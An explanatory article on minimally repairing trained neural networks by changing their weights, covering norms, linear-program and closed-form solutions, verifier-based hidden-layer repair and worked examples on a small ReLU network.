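# Minimal weight modification of neural networks and the complexity of optimal repair

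## The problem of repairing a network with the smallest weight change

Minimal weight modification is the task of correcting a trained neural network by changing its weights, the numbers set by training, as little as possible. The original network breaks a stated requirement. For example, an image classifier might mislabel a certain photograph, or a collision-avoidance controller might steer an aircraft towards another one. The goal is a network of the same shape that meets the requirement, with a guarantee that no smaller change would have been enough. The subject belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and, more recently, of neural networks. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) gives the basic definitions. Computers can solve some versions of the task routinely,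 but other versions are probably harder than verification, which is already hard.

### Layers, weights and labels

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers, each made of nodes called neurons. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. Every neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through an activation function. There is one weight for each connection between two neurons. The activation function in most of the work on repair is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If V₁ is the column of input values, Wᵢ the table of weights leading into layer i and Bᵢ its column of biases, then each hidden layer computes

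Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

and the output layer computes the same thing without the ReLU. The architecture of the network is the number of layers, their sizes and the choice of activation function. The weights are not part of it, so a repair can change them and leave the architecture alone.

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern for a given input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. The network's output is a linear function of the input as long as this pattern stays the same, and it becomes a different linear function when a neuron switches.

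A classifier has one output neuron per label and assigns the label whose neuron has the highest score. Goldberger and colleagues break ties arbitrarily, while Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, picks the lowest-numbered of the tied labels.

The smallest useful example is a network that Goldberger and colleagues use throughout their paper. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and all its biases are zero. The weights into the first hidden neuron are 1 and −2, and those into the second are 2 and −1. The weights into the first output are 1 and −1, and those into the second are −1 and 1. On the input ⟨3, 4⟩ the computation runs as follows:

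- first hidden neuron: ReLU(1·3 − 2·4) = ReLU(−5) = 0
- second hidden neuron: ReLU(2·3 − 1·4) = ReLU(2) = 2
- first output: 1·0 − 1·2 = −2
- second output: −1·0 + 1·2 = 2

So the hidden values are ⟨0, 2⟩, the outputs are ⟨−2, 2⟩, and the network assigns label 2. Suppose the correct label is 1. The margin, here the first output minus the second, is −2 − 2 = −4, and a repair has to raise it to at least 0.

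Only four of this small network's eight weights, the two entering the second hidden neuron and the two leaving it, have an immediate effect on the output for ⟨3, 4⟩. The first hidden neuron is off, with a weighted sum of −5, so a slight change to either weight entering it doesn't affect the output. Changing the two weights leaving it has no effect either as long as the neuron stays off, because they are multiplied by zero.

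### Specifications and verifiers

A specification requires the network's outputs to satisfy stated linear conditions for stated inputs. It is written A·N(x) ≤ b, where N(x) is the column of output scores on the input x, and the table A and column b hold the coefficients. For example, "Label 1 on ⟨3, 4⟩" becomes the condition that the second score minus the first is at most 0. The format also covers networks that are not classifiers. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a first output that must lie between 3 and 5. Nobody can write down in linear inequalities which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and, as Bollig remarks, anyone who could would probably not need the network. People can, however, write down the right label for particular pictures, a requirement that small disturbances leave a label unchanged, or a safety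 rule for a controller.

Refaeli and Katz require the right score to beat the wrong one by at least a small safety gap μ, which is 0.1 in their example. The gap avoids ties, and it also matters for defining a smallest change. If the specification only demanded a strictly higher score, no smallest change would exist, because any successful change could be shrunk slightly and still succeed. The gap also protects against rounding errors on a real computer, which can push a margin of exactly zero above or below zero.

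Checking a specification on one input is easy: run the network and look. Checking it on every input in a region, such as a box that allows each pixel to vary a little, is the job of a verifier. The user supplies the region and the negation of the desired property, and the verifier searches for an input in the region that satisfies this negation. Such an input is a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds. *Soundness* and *completeness* are the two virtues of a verifier, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines them briefly: a sound verifier declares only true properties true, and a complete one declares every true property true. Given enough time, a verifier with both virtues ends with either a proof or a counterexample. (The proof concerns the network as a mathematical object. The same paper exploits differences between full-precision networks and their deployed versions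 to mislead every sound verifier that its authors know of.)

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe how the leading verifiers work. The verifier replaces each undecided neuron, a ReLU that could be either on or off within the region, with straight lines above and below it. This gives a quickly computed lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If not, the verifier takes the point where the simplified network fails and tests it on the real one. If the real network also fails there, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise the approximation was too loose, so the verifier picks an undecided neuron, splits the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off, and repeats the process on each. This splitting takes most of the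 time, because k undecided neurons can produce as many as 2ᵏ cases.

For ReLU networks with linear conditions, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Even so, tools have become good at many practical cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest round of an annual contest between these tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The verifier α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

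### The budget and the minimum

Verification takes the network as fixed and looks for an input. Goldberger and colleagues turned this round: they fixed the inputs and looked for a network. Their *modification problem* has four ingredients: a network N, a finite list of inputs, a condition on the labels of those inputs, and a budget δ. The problem is to find a network N′ that satisfies the condition and lies within distance δ of N, or to establish that there is none. In the *minimal modification problem* the budget disappears, and the aim is the N′ closest to N among all those that satisfy the condition. Refaeli and Katz write the general version as an optimisation. With θ for the original weights and θ′ for the new ones,

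minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to Aₓ·N(x; θ′) ≤ bₓ for every listed input x,

where N(x; θ′) is the output on x under the new weights, and each input may have its own conditions Aₓ and bₓ.

A method for the budget version also solves the minimal version, up to a small tolerance, by binary search. If a repair of size 8 is known, the search first tests a budget of 4. It then tests 2 if a repair exists within that budget, or 6 if not, and keeps halving the range in this way. Ten tests locate the minimum to within 0.01. If the method for a single budget is sound and complete, so is the search built on it. Complexity theorists can therefore learn about the optimisation problem by studying the yes-or-no question about a budget.

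The smallest change is defined relative to the weights that are allowed to change. The minimum when all weights may change is never larger than the minimum when only the last layer may change. There may also be no repair. For example, if two inputs produce the same hidden values just before the last layer, no change to that layer can give them different labels.

### Four ways to measure the change

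Goldberger and colleagues measure distance weight by weight, which makes sense only because the two networks share an architecture. Their example is a second version of the small network, in which the weights into the hidden layer change by 0.5, −1, −1 and 0.5, both weights out of the first hidden neuron change by −0.5, and the remaining two stay the same. They calculate the L1 and L∞ distances, and the other two common distances can be computed from the same eight differences.

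| Weight distance | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many weights changed | 6 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 4 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 1 |

This second network is not a repair. On ⟨3, 4⟩ its hidden values are ⟨0, 1⟩ and its outputs are ⟨−1, 1⟩, so changing six weights halved the margin to −2 but left the label at 2. Distance measures how far the weights have moved, regardless of whether the change is useful.

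The choice of distance strongly affects what a minimal repair looks like. L∞ measures only the largest change, so once one weight has moved by some amount, every other weight can move by as much without increasing the distance. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, so minimising it tends to concentrate the change where it has most effect. When Goldberger and colleagues forced a digit recogniser to change its answer on one image, with 1,500 weights in the last layer to choose from, the smallest L∞ change altered nearly all of them, while the smallest L1 change altered one. L0 counts the changed weights, regardless of how far each moves. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, uses it to define repair in which at most k parameters may change, subject to separate limits on how far each can move.

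### Lists of inputs and regions of inputs

The definitions above concern a finite list of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, set this case, pointwise repair, beside a second one in which the specification covers whole polytopes, that is, regions with flat sides that contain infinitely many inputs. The second case is region repair. One of their examples starts from a picture of a handwritten digit and a foggy copy of it. A pointwise repair makes the network read the foggy copy correctly. A region repair can cover every picture on the straight line between the two, and so every thickness of fog in between. (The networks they produce carry a second set of weights and therefore have a new architecture, so they are not repairs in the strict sense of changing the weights alone.)

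For the small network, pointwise repair requires the network to assign label 1 to ⟨3, 4⟩. Region repair might require label 1 for every input in the square where the first coordinate lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and the second between 3.9 and 4.1. Any repair for this square also repairs its centre, ⟨3, 4⟩, so the minimal region repair is at least as large as the minimal pointwise repair.

The bigger difference is in how a proposed repair is checked. A repair for a list of inputs can be checked by running the new network on each one, but a repair for a region requires a verifier, and so an NP-complete search to check even a single candidate. In Wurm's version of the problem, some choice of new weights must work for all inputs in a region.

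A list may also include inputs that the network already handles correctly, with the condition that their labels stay the same. This protects only the inputs on the list. *WARP* (2026) applies this approach to one layer of a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, using some constraints to correct the faulty samples and others to preserve a set of good ones.

### Why people wanted the change to be minimal

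The obvious way to correct a network, retraining it with the faulty inputs added to its training data, often fails. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the fullest account of why. Their example is SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters that correctly labels only 18% of a set of naturally confusing photographs. They report that training even this small network takes days or weeks. The original data may be unavailable because they are private medical records or a company's property, because a privacy rule required their deletion, or because someone lost them. Retraining can also change the network in arbitrary ways and introduce new mistakes.

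Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on only the faulty inputs, takes less computation and does not need the old data. But the network forgets some of what it knew as it learns the new examples. When fine-tuning fails, the user also cannot tell whether no repair exists or whether different training settings would have found one.

Minimal modification answers some of these complaints directly. It needs no training data beyond the inputs in the specification, and an exact method can prove that no repair exists within the allowed weight change. Its answer to the complaint about new mistakes is only an expectation. Goldberger and colleagues argue that a minimal change is less likely to disturb the network on inputs where its behaviour is acceptable. Refaeli and Katz likewise reason that the original network is mostly right, so the repaired one should stay close to it. Wurm argues from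 certification that when a network fails, the patch has to be small enough that the rest of the safety case still holds.

The expectation also underlies the use of minimal weight changes to test watermarks. Vendors can train a network to give odd, prescribed answers to a set of secret inputs, and later use those inputs to recognise a stolen copy. Goldberger and colleagues measure the strength of such a watermark by the smallest weight change that removes it. A large minimum helps the vendor only if a thief who changes the weights that much also spoils the network.

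The hypothesis is that, of two repairs that correct the same mistake, the one with the smaller weight distance changes fewer of the network's other answers. This does not follow from the definitions, because the optimisation contains no term for inputs outside the specification. There is also some reason to doubt it, since *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that changing even one weight can affect the output everywhere. Testing the hypothesis means running the original and repaired networks on inputs not used in the repair and counting the answers that differ.

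## Changing only the last layer: linear programs and exact formulas

Minimal repairs are easiest to compute when only the last layer may change. If the earlier weights stay as they are, so do the hidden values that reach the last layer for each listed input, and one run of the network on that input supplies them. Each output score is then a sum of unknown weights multiplied by known numbers. With v for the last hidden values, W for the last layer's original weights and Δ for the change to them,

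scoreᵢ = Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ + Δᵢⱼ)·vⱼ,

which is linear in Δ. If weights in an earlier layer could also move, vⱼ would depend on further unknowns through a ReLU, and the score would contain products of unknowns.

### The program for the small network

A linear program asks for the smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and commercial solvers such as Gurobi routinely handle very large ones. In the running example, the input ⟨3, 4⟩ has hidden values ⟨0, 2⟩. Let w₁ and w₂ be the changes to the two weights leaving the first hidden neuron, and w₃ and w₄ the changes to the weights from the second hidden neuron to the first and second outputs. For L∞ distance, Goldberger and colleagues write the problem as follows:

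minimise M
subject to −M ≤ wᵢ ≤ M for each of the four changes, and
0·(1 + w₁) + 2·(−1 + w₃) ≥ 0·(−1 + w₂) + 2·(1 + w₄).

The extra variable M is at least as large as the size of every change, so minimising M minimises the largest change. The last condition simplifies to w₃ − w₄ ≥ 2. Two numbers between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so M must be at least 1, and w₃ = 1, w₄ = −1 achieves this. These changes bring both weights to 0, and the two scores tie at 0. With the safety gap of 0.1, M rises to 1.025. The changes w₁ and w₂ are multiplied by a hidden value of 0, so they can take any value between −1 and 1 without affecting the scores or the distance.

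Adding inputs to the list adds inequalities but no new weights to adjust, so the linear program can become infeasible. Suppose that ⟨3, 4⟩ must get label 1 while ⟨4, 3⟩ keeps its present label 2. The hidden values of ⟨4, 3⟩ are ⟨0, 5⟩, which is 2.5 times those of ⟨3, 4⟩. The margin for ⟨4, 3⟩ is therefore 2.5 times the margin for ⟨3, 4⟩ whatever the last layer's weights, and the two can't have opposite signs. If the program requires a safety gap, no repair exists.

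*WARP* gives this lack of adjustable weights as its reason for not changing the last layer in Transformers. Its classifiers have two labels and 768 last hidden values, so the last layer has 1,536 weights. Only the difference between the two rows of weights affects the label, which leaves 768 useful unknowns. A repair exists for any choice of labels if no listed input's hidden values are a weighted sum of the others', but this can hold for at most 768 inputs, and one experiment lists 908. *WARP* instead changes the layer before, which has 589,824 weights. The margin isn't linear in those weights, so the method replaces it with a linear approximation, finds the smallest L2 change that solves the approximate problem, applies it and repeats. Four to six rounds corrected every faulty sample in all four set-ups. The total change may not be minimal, because each round solves an approximate problem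 and searches a restricted family of changes.

### The smallest change for one input

For a single input there is no need for a solver. Let m be the amount by which the wrong label's score exceeds the right label's, which is 4 in the example. Let a be the change to the weights entering the right label's output, and b the change to those entering the wrong label's. The repair has to satisfy

(a − b)·v ≥ m.

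What remains is to find the most that a change of a given size can add to the left-hand side.

Under L∞ distance, no weight may move by more than some amount t. Since hidden values are never negative after a ReLU, the best repair raises every weight in a by t and lowers every weight in b by t. This gains 2t‖v‖₁, where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the hidden values. Under L1 distance, a unit of change to a weight gains as much as the hidden value it multiplies, so all the change should go to a weight on the largest hidden value, ‖v‖∞. Under L2 distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to √2·‖v‖₂ per unit, where ‖v‖₂ is the Euclidean length of v. The repair achieves this by raising the weights in a and lowering those in b, each in proportion to its hidden value.

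| Weight distance | Smallest repair | In the example | Weights that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | m / (2‖v‖₁) | 4 / (2·2) = 1 | all those from active neurons to the two outputs, equally |
| L1 | m / ‖v‖∞ | 4 / 2 = 2 | one, from the most active neuron |
| L2 | m / (√2·‖v‖₂) | 4 / (√2·2) = √2 | all those from active neurons to the two outputs, in proportion to activity |

With more than two labels, m is the gap between the right label's score and the highest score. The L∞ and L1 formulas remain exact. In L∞, the repair can lower the weights of every rival without increasing the norm of the change, and in L1 it can use the whole change to raise the right label's score above all the rivals' scores. The L2 formula becomes a lower bound, because a third label may still score higher when the right label has drawn level with the original top scorer.

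The running example has only one active hidden neuron, so it shows little of how the distances differ. With hidden values ⟨1, 2, 5⟩ and the same gap of 4, the L∞ repair changes six weights by 0.25 each. The L1 repair changes only one weight, by 0.8. The L2 repair changes all six, by about 0.07, 0.13 and 0.33 for each of the two outputs, for a distance of about 0.52.

These formulas explain why, in Goldberger and colleagues' digit recogniser, the L∞ repair changed nearly all 1,500 last-layer weights and the L1 repair changed only one. The recogniser has 150 hidden neurons, so the L∞ formula requires at most 300 weights to change. The other 1,200 lead to the eight outputs not involved, and the solver can change them by up to the same amount without increasing the L∞ distance. In the example shown in the paper, the single L1 change was about 35.3, while no weight in the L∞ repair changed by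 more than about 0.32. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the hidden values on that image added up to roughly 55 times the largest of them. Many neurons were moderately active, which is when spreading a change across the weights reduces the L∞ distance most.

An L1 repair for several inputs usually changes more than one weight, but not many more. By linear programming theory, some optimal solution changes no more weights than there are inequalities. When Goldberger and colleagues repaired a collision-avoidance network for a growing list of counterexamples, the first two L1 repairs changed one weight each and the third changed two.

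### Does L1 distance rule out a linear program?

Goldberger and colleagues thought that it did. They wrote that the absolute values in the L1 distance prevented them from encoding the problem as a linear program, and they handed it to a verifier that supports absolute values. But a standard device removes the absolute values. Replace each change wᵢ by a difference pᵢ − qᵢ of two non-negative variables, and minimise the sum of all the p's and q's. If both pᵢ and qᵢ were positive, subtracting the smaller from each would leave wᵢ as it was and lower the total, so at the optimum one of them is zero and pᵢ + qᵢ equals |wᵢ|. For the running example this gives

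minimise p₁ + q₁ + p₂ + q₂ + p₃ + q₃ + p₄ + q₄
subject to (p₃ − q₃) − (p₄ − q₄) ≥ 2, with every variable at least 0.

The minimum is 2, which matches the formula. One solution has p₃ = 2, which raises the weight from the second hidden neuron to the first output from −1 to 1. Another has q₄ = 2, which lowers the weight from the same neuron to the second output from 1 to −1. Using separate variables for increases and decreases doubles the number of variables, from 1,500 to 3,000 for the digit recogniser, but a solver can easily handle that many. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that auxiliary variables allow both L1 and L∞ objectives to be written as linear programs, and they minimise such distances in their own repairs.

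In the 2020 results, Goldberger and colleagues removed all 100 watermarks from the digit recogniser at once with L∞ distance and Gurobi, but with L1 distance they stopped at five because the computation had become too slow. The choice of encoding probably affected these results, so the difference is poor evidence that L1 repair is inherently harder.

Watermark removal cannot be written as a single linear program because of its specification. The network must give the image any label except its current one, so with ten digits, at least one of the nine other labels must score at least as high as the current label. A linear program requires all its conditions to hold together and cannot express "or". For one image, it is enough to solve one program per alternative label and keep the smallest change. The closed forms also show which label needs the smallest change. The hidden values are the same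 whichever label replaces the current one, so it is the label with the smallest gap, the runner-up. Goldberger and colleagues observed this for each of their 100 watermarks. They concluded that a resilient watermark needs a large gap between its first and second labels, but by the formulas the gap matters only relative to the size of the hidden values.

Five watermark images with nine alternative labels each give 59,049 combinations of new labels, and a hundred images give more than 10⁹⁵. A single linear program can find the smallest change that produces one chosen combination for all hundred images, but another combination might need a smaller change.

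Sotoudeh and Thakur faced the same difficulty with an aircraft collision-avoidance network whose safety rule allowed either of two manoeuvres. At each point, they required the manoeuvre that the original network had scored higher. Any network that obeys this stricter rule also obeys the original one, so the repair is valid, but the original rule may allow a smaller repair.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the "or" and pay for it with a harder kind of program. Their networks make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant credit, from the sign of one score. The specification requires that people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender all get the same decision, whichever it is. For each listed person the program contains a lower bound LB and an upper bound UB on the score over that whole group of similar people,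 and either LB ≥ 0 or UB < 0 must hold. A variable Z that can only be 0 or 1 makes the choice, through the two conditions

LB ≥ −K·(1 − Z) and UB < K·Z,

where K is a very large constant. If Z = 1, the first condition becomes LB ≥ 0 and the second is so loose that it has no effect. If Z = 0, the roles are reversed. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its objective is the L1 change to the last layer. Once the Z's have values, everything left is an ordinary linear program, so the whole-number variables come from the "or" and not from the L1 distance. (The method first adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent, so the minimum applies only to the last step.)

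### An exact formula for any one layer

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) derive the smallest L2 change to any single layer, including hidden ones. Their problem is stricter than repair as defined so far because the user prescribes the exact output scores for every listed input, whereas a repair usually only needs the right label to score highest.

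The derivation has three steps. First, run the listed inputs as far as the chosen layer and write the values that enter it as the columns of a table R. Next, work backwards from the target scores through the later layers, to find the weighted sums that the chosen layer would have to produce. Let D be the table of these sums minus the present ones. The change Δ to the layer's weights must then satisfy Δ·R = D, and the smallest Δ that does so is

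Δ = D·R⁺,

where R⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that every table of numbers has. The proof is short. Any other solution equals D·R⁺ plus some Q with Q·R = 0. The rows of Q are perpendicular to every column of R, while the rows of D·R⁺ are combinations of those columns. By Pythagoras the squared lengths add, so Q can only make the change longer.

For a single input, R is one column v and D is one column d, and the distance is ‖d‖₂/‖v‖₂. In the last layer of the running example, changing the scores from ⟨−2, 2⟩ to ⟨0, 0⟩ requires d = ⟨2, −2⟩, so the distance is 2√2/2 = √2, which matches the table above. For several inputs, an exact solution may not exist, as with ⟨3, 4⟩ and ⟨4, 3⟩ earlier. The formula then gives the change that best fits the targets by least squares, which isn't a repair.

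If only k of the listed inputs get new outputs, the change Δ therefore has rank at most k, where rank is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to build the change. For one corrected input the rank is 1, so 1,536 numbers describe the whole change to a layer of 768 by 768 weights, though that change can still alter every weight in the layer. The change can also be large if a faulty input enters the layer with almost the same values as an input whose scores must stay fixed, because producing very different outputs from nearly identical values takes large weights.

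The second step requires the later layers to be locally invertible, meaning that near the present values, their inputs can be recovered from their outputs. Smooth activations can meet this condition, and so can LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. An ordinary ReLU meets it only where the relevant neurons are on, both before and after the change, because all negative sums produce the same output, zero. The later weights must also be invertible. The hidden layer of the running example meets neither requirement. Its first neuron is off for ⟨3, 4⟩, and the two output scores are always opposites, so no hidden values could produce, say, ⟨3, 1⟩. Where exact inversion is impossible, Evans and Tanner suggest using any feasible earlier values that lead to the target, which gives an upper bound on the minimum.

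They tested the theorem on a five-layer LeakyReLU network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. For one point, they chose target scores by moving the top two labels' scores towards each other by equal amounts until their order just switched, and used the formula to compute the distance for each layer. They then trained one layer at a time to change the point's label, penalizing the size of the weight change at three different strengths.

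| Layer | Formula's distance | Largest change that failed | Smallest change that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.043 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.130 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.091 | 0.112 |

No label changed below the formula's distance. This test is tight for layers 4 and 5, where successes were only about 6% above that distance, but loose for layers 1 and 2, where no run was near it. Smaller changes might work in the hidden layers, because the formula gives the minimum for one set of target scores, and other scores with the same winner may need a smaller weight change. In the last layer, moving the two scores by equal amounts swaps them with the smallest weight change, but this need not hold in earlier layers. For layer 2, a straight line through the two failed runs reaches a margin of zero at a distance of about 0.17,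 below the formula's 0.198, though this extrapolates from only two points.

A second theorem in the same paper gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on the choice of target scores. Closing a score gap of m requires moving the weights an L2 distance of at least m/(√2·L), where L bounds how fast the scores change with the weights. For the last layer, L is ‖v‖₂ and the bound equals the exact minimum.

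Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the trouble with ReLUs in hidden layers by using a decoupled network, which contains two copies of the original. The activation copy keeps the old weights and records which neurons are on for each input. The value copy computes the output. Each of its neurons outputs its weighted sum, even if negative, when the matching neuron in the activation copy is on, and zero otherwise. A repair changes weights only in the value copy, so the activation pattern for each input stays fixed and the output is linear in the weights of any one layer. A linear program then finds the smallest change to that layer that works, or proves that none does. For 752 photographs, about four-fifths of which SqueezeNet had misclassified, the method found repairs in seven of the ten layers they tried, ran out of time on one and proved that changing either of the other two alone could not work.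 But the smallest repair for the decoupled network may not repair the ordinary one. In the running example, with a safety gap of 0.1, lowering one weight into the second hidden neuron by 0.5125 repairs the decoupled network by bringing that neuron's sum to −0.05 and the scores to ⟨0.05, −0.05⟩. In the ordinary network, the ReLU turns −0.05 into 0, so the scores tie and the same change fails. A small change may also repair the ordinary network but not the decoupled one, because it switches on a useful neuron that the decoupled network would keep off.

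## Changing one hidden layer with a verifier or a mixed-integer solver

Repairing a hidden layer of an ordinary network, without a second copy of its weights, can switch neurons on or off. The scores are then no longer linear in the weight change, so a linear program can't represent them. Verifiers routinely handle this switching, and Goldberger and colleagues found a way to restate the repair of a single layer as a problem a verifier can solve.

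### Exchanging weights and inputs

Suppose that only layer i may change and that the list contains one input x. The construction has four steps.

1. Run the network on x as far as the layer before i, and record the values v that enter layer i. They don't depend on layer i's weights, so they are the same before and after any repair.
2. Let Δ be the unknown change to the layer's weights. The weighted sum of neuron j was sⱼ and becomes sⱼ + Σₖ Δⱼₖ·vₖ.
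3. Build a new network whose inputs are the entries of Δ. In its first layer, the connection from Δⱼₖ to neuron j has weight vₖ, and neuron j has bias sⱼ. Every later layer is a copy of the original.
4. Ask a verifier whether any Δ with all its entries between −δ and δ makes the new network's output meet the specification.

The layer's input values v now serve as weights, and the weight changes serve as inputs. This gives an ordinary ReLU network with known weights, so any verifier for such networks can handle the query. The user describes the good output instead of the bad one, so a point the verifier returns is a repair, not a counterexample. If the verifier proves that no such point exists, no repair of this layer fits within the budget δ.

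The other layers must stay fixed in this construction, because changing two layers brings back products of unknowns, which ordinary layers don't compute. Goldberger and colleagues describe the construction for hidden layers but ran experiments only on the last layer.

### The small network again

In the running example, let w₁ and w₃ now be the changes to the two weights entering the first hidden neuron, and w₂ and w₄ the changes to those entering the second. On the input ⟨3, 4⟩ the first hidden neuron's sum becomes 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5, and the second's becomes 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2. The last layer subtracts one hidden value from the other, so label 1 scores at least as high as label 2 when

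ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) ≥ ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

Under an L∞ budget of δ, each pair of changes can move its sum by up to 3δ + 4δ = 7δ in either direction. The best plan is to raise the first sum and lower the second as far as possible, which gives a margin of

2·ReLU(7δ − 5) − 2·ReLU(2 − 7δ).

This margin starts at −4, reaches 0 at δ = 2/7, stays at 0 until δ = 5/7, and then becomes positive.

Lowering both weights into the second hidden neuron by δ = 2/7 (about 0.286) brings that neuron's sum to 0. The first neuron is still off, so both scores are 0. If a tie counts as success, this is the minimal repair. For label 1 to score strictly higher, the first neuron must switch on, which requires δ above 5/7 (about 0.714). Both values are below the last layer's minimum of 1.

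| Requirement on ⟨3, 4⟩ | Last layer, L∞ | Hidden layer, L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| tie allowed | 1 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 |
| label 1 ahead by 0.1 | 1.025 | 5.05/7 ≈ 0.721 |

For a safety gap of μ, the last layer's minimum is 1 + μ/4, which approaches 1, the value for a tie, as μ approaches 0. The hidden layer's minimum is (5 + μ/2)/7, which approaches 5/7, although a tie requires only 2/7. Requiring any positive safety gap therefore makes the smallest hidden-layer repair more than two and a half times as large as the repair for a tie.

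The smaller repair turns off both hidden neurons on ⟨3, 4⟩, so the modified network outputs the scores ⟨0, 0⟩. It gives the same scores for every input with positive coordinates whose second coordinate is at least 4/3 of its first. Whether ⟨3, 4⟩ then gets label 1 depends on the rule for breaking ties. Under the rule in Bollig's lecture notes, the lowest-numbered label wins and the repair succeeds, but it would fail if the labels were numbered the other way round.

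It is easy to allow a tie by accident, because the verification method in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handles ≤, ≥ and = directly and leaves strict inequalities to extensions. Rounding is another reason to specify a gap. In the 2026 verification contest, Ladner and colleagues put counterexamples that met the output condition only to within 0.0001 in a separate category. These earned full points but could not refute another tool's proof of the opposite result. A repair with a margin of zero would be a similar borderline case, while a gap of 0.1 is a thousand times the tolerance.

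The formula for the margin in the example generalises to cases where the last hidden layer may change, the list has one input, and only two labels matter. Each hidden neuron has its own incoming weights, so the repair can push every neuron in the helpful direction at once, and the best margin for a given δ is a directly computable sum. A verifier becomes useful when several inputs or several rival labels pull the same neuron in different directions, or when there are further ReLU layers between the change and the output.

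### One copy for each listed input

A second listed input sends different values into the layer, so it needs its own copy of the new network, with its own first-layer weights and biases. All the copies take the same set of weight changes as input. Goldberger and colleagues join the copies into one large network and require every copy's output to meet its part of the specification.

No change to the last layer gives ⟨3, 4⟩ label 1 while ⟨4, 3⟩ keeps label 2, but a change to the hidden layer can. The copy for ⟨4, 3⟩ has the hidden-layer sums 4w₁ + 3w₃ − 2 and 4w₂ + 3w₄ + 5. Setting w₁ = w₃ = 5.05/7, w₂ = 0 and w₄ = −0.5 satisfies both conditions. On ⟨3, 4⟩ the sums are 3.05 and 3, so the scores are ⟨0.05, −0.05⟩ and label 1 is ahead by 0.1. On ⟨4, 3⟩ the sums are 3.05 and 3.5, so the scores are ⟨−0.45, 0.45⟩ and label 2 is ahead by 0.9. The largest change is still about 0.721, so in this case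 the extra condition does not require a larger change.

Until recently, users had to do the joining by hand. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, could not express a property that involved several applications of a network. It also lacked linear arithmetic constraints, which an L1 budget needs because it limits the sum of the changes. An L∞ budget only limits each change separately. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) gives the successor language a precise syntax and meaning, and the language allows a query to declare several networks. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of their contest came in both the old and new formats.

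### Searching for the smallest budget

The verifier can now serve as the yes-or-no test in the binary search on the budget. Starting from a known repair of size U, the search reaches a tolerance of τ in

log₂(U/τ) calls, rounded up.

In the example with a gap of 0.1, a budget of 1 is enough, so U = 1. The search tries 0.5 (no), 0.75 (yes), 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.71875 (all no) and 0.734375 (yes). Six calls place the minimum between 0.719 and 0.734, and ten calls locate it to within 0.001. Halving the tolerance takes only one more call, so the running time depends mainly on how long each call takes. A "yes" can more than halve the range, because the repair returned with it may be smaller than the budget tested.

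Larger budgets leave more neurons undecided. At δ = 0.25, the first hidden neuron is off and the second is on for every change within the budget, so the verifier has no cases to consider. At 0.5 the second neuron is undecided, and at 0.75 both are.

A sound and complete verifier eventually answers every query correctly. In practice users set a time limit, and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some queries. A search that stalls this way still bounds the size of the minimal repair, from above by the smallest repair found and from below by the largest budget ruled out. The repair can come from any training method, and the lower bound can come from a fast, incomplete verifier, since it too can prove that a budget is too small.

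### Splitting on ReLU cases

Goldberger and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex. Both belong to a family called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised solver, in this case for linear inequalities. Each ReLU amounts to one choice, on (a sum of at least 0) or off (a sum of at most 0), and fixing every choice leaves only linear conditions. The example has two ReLUs and therefore four linear programs:

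| First neuron | Second neuron | Smallest δ, tie allowed | Smallest δ, gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 2/7 | none |
| off | on | 2/7 | none |
| on | off | 5/7 | 5.05/7 |
| on | on | 5/7 | 5.05/7 |

(The cases overlap where a sum is exactly 0, which is why some rows agree.)

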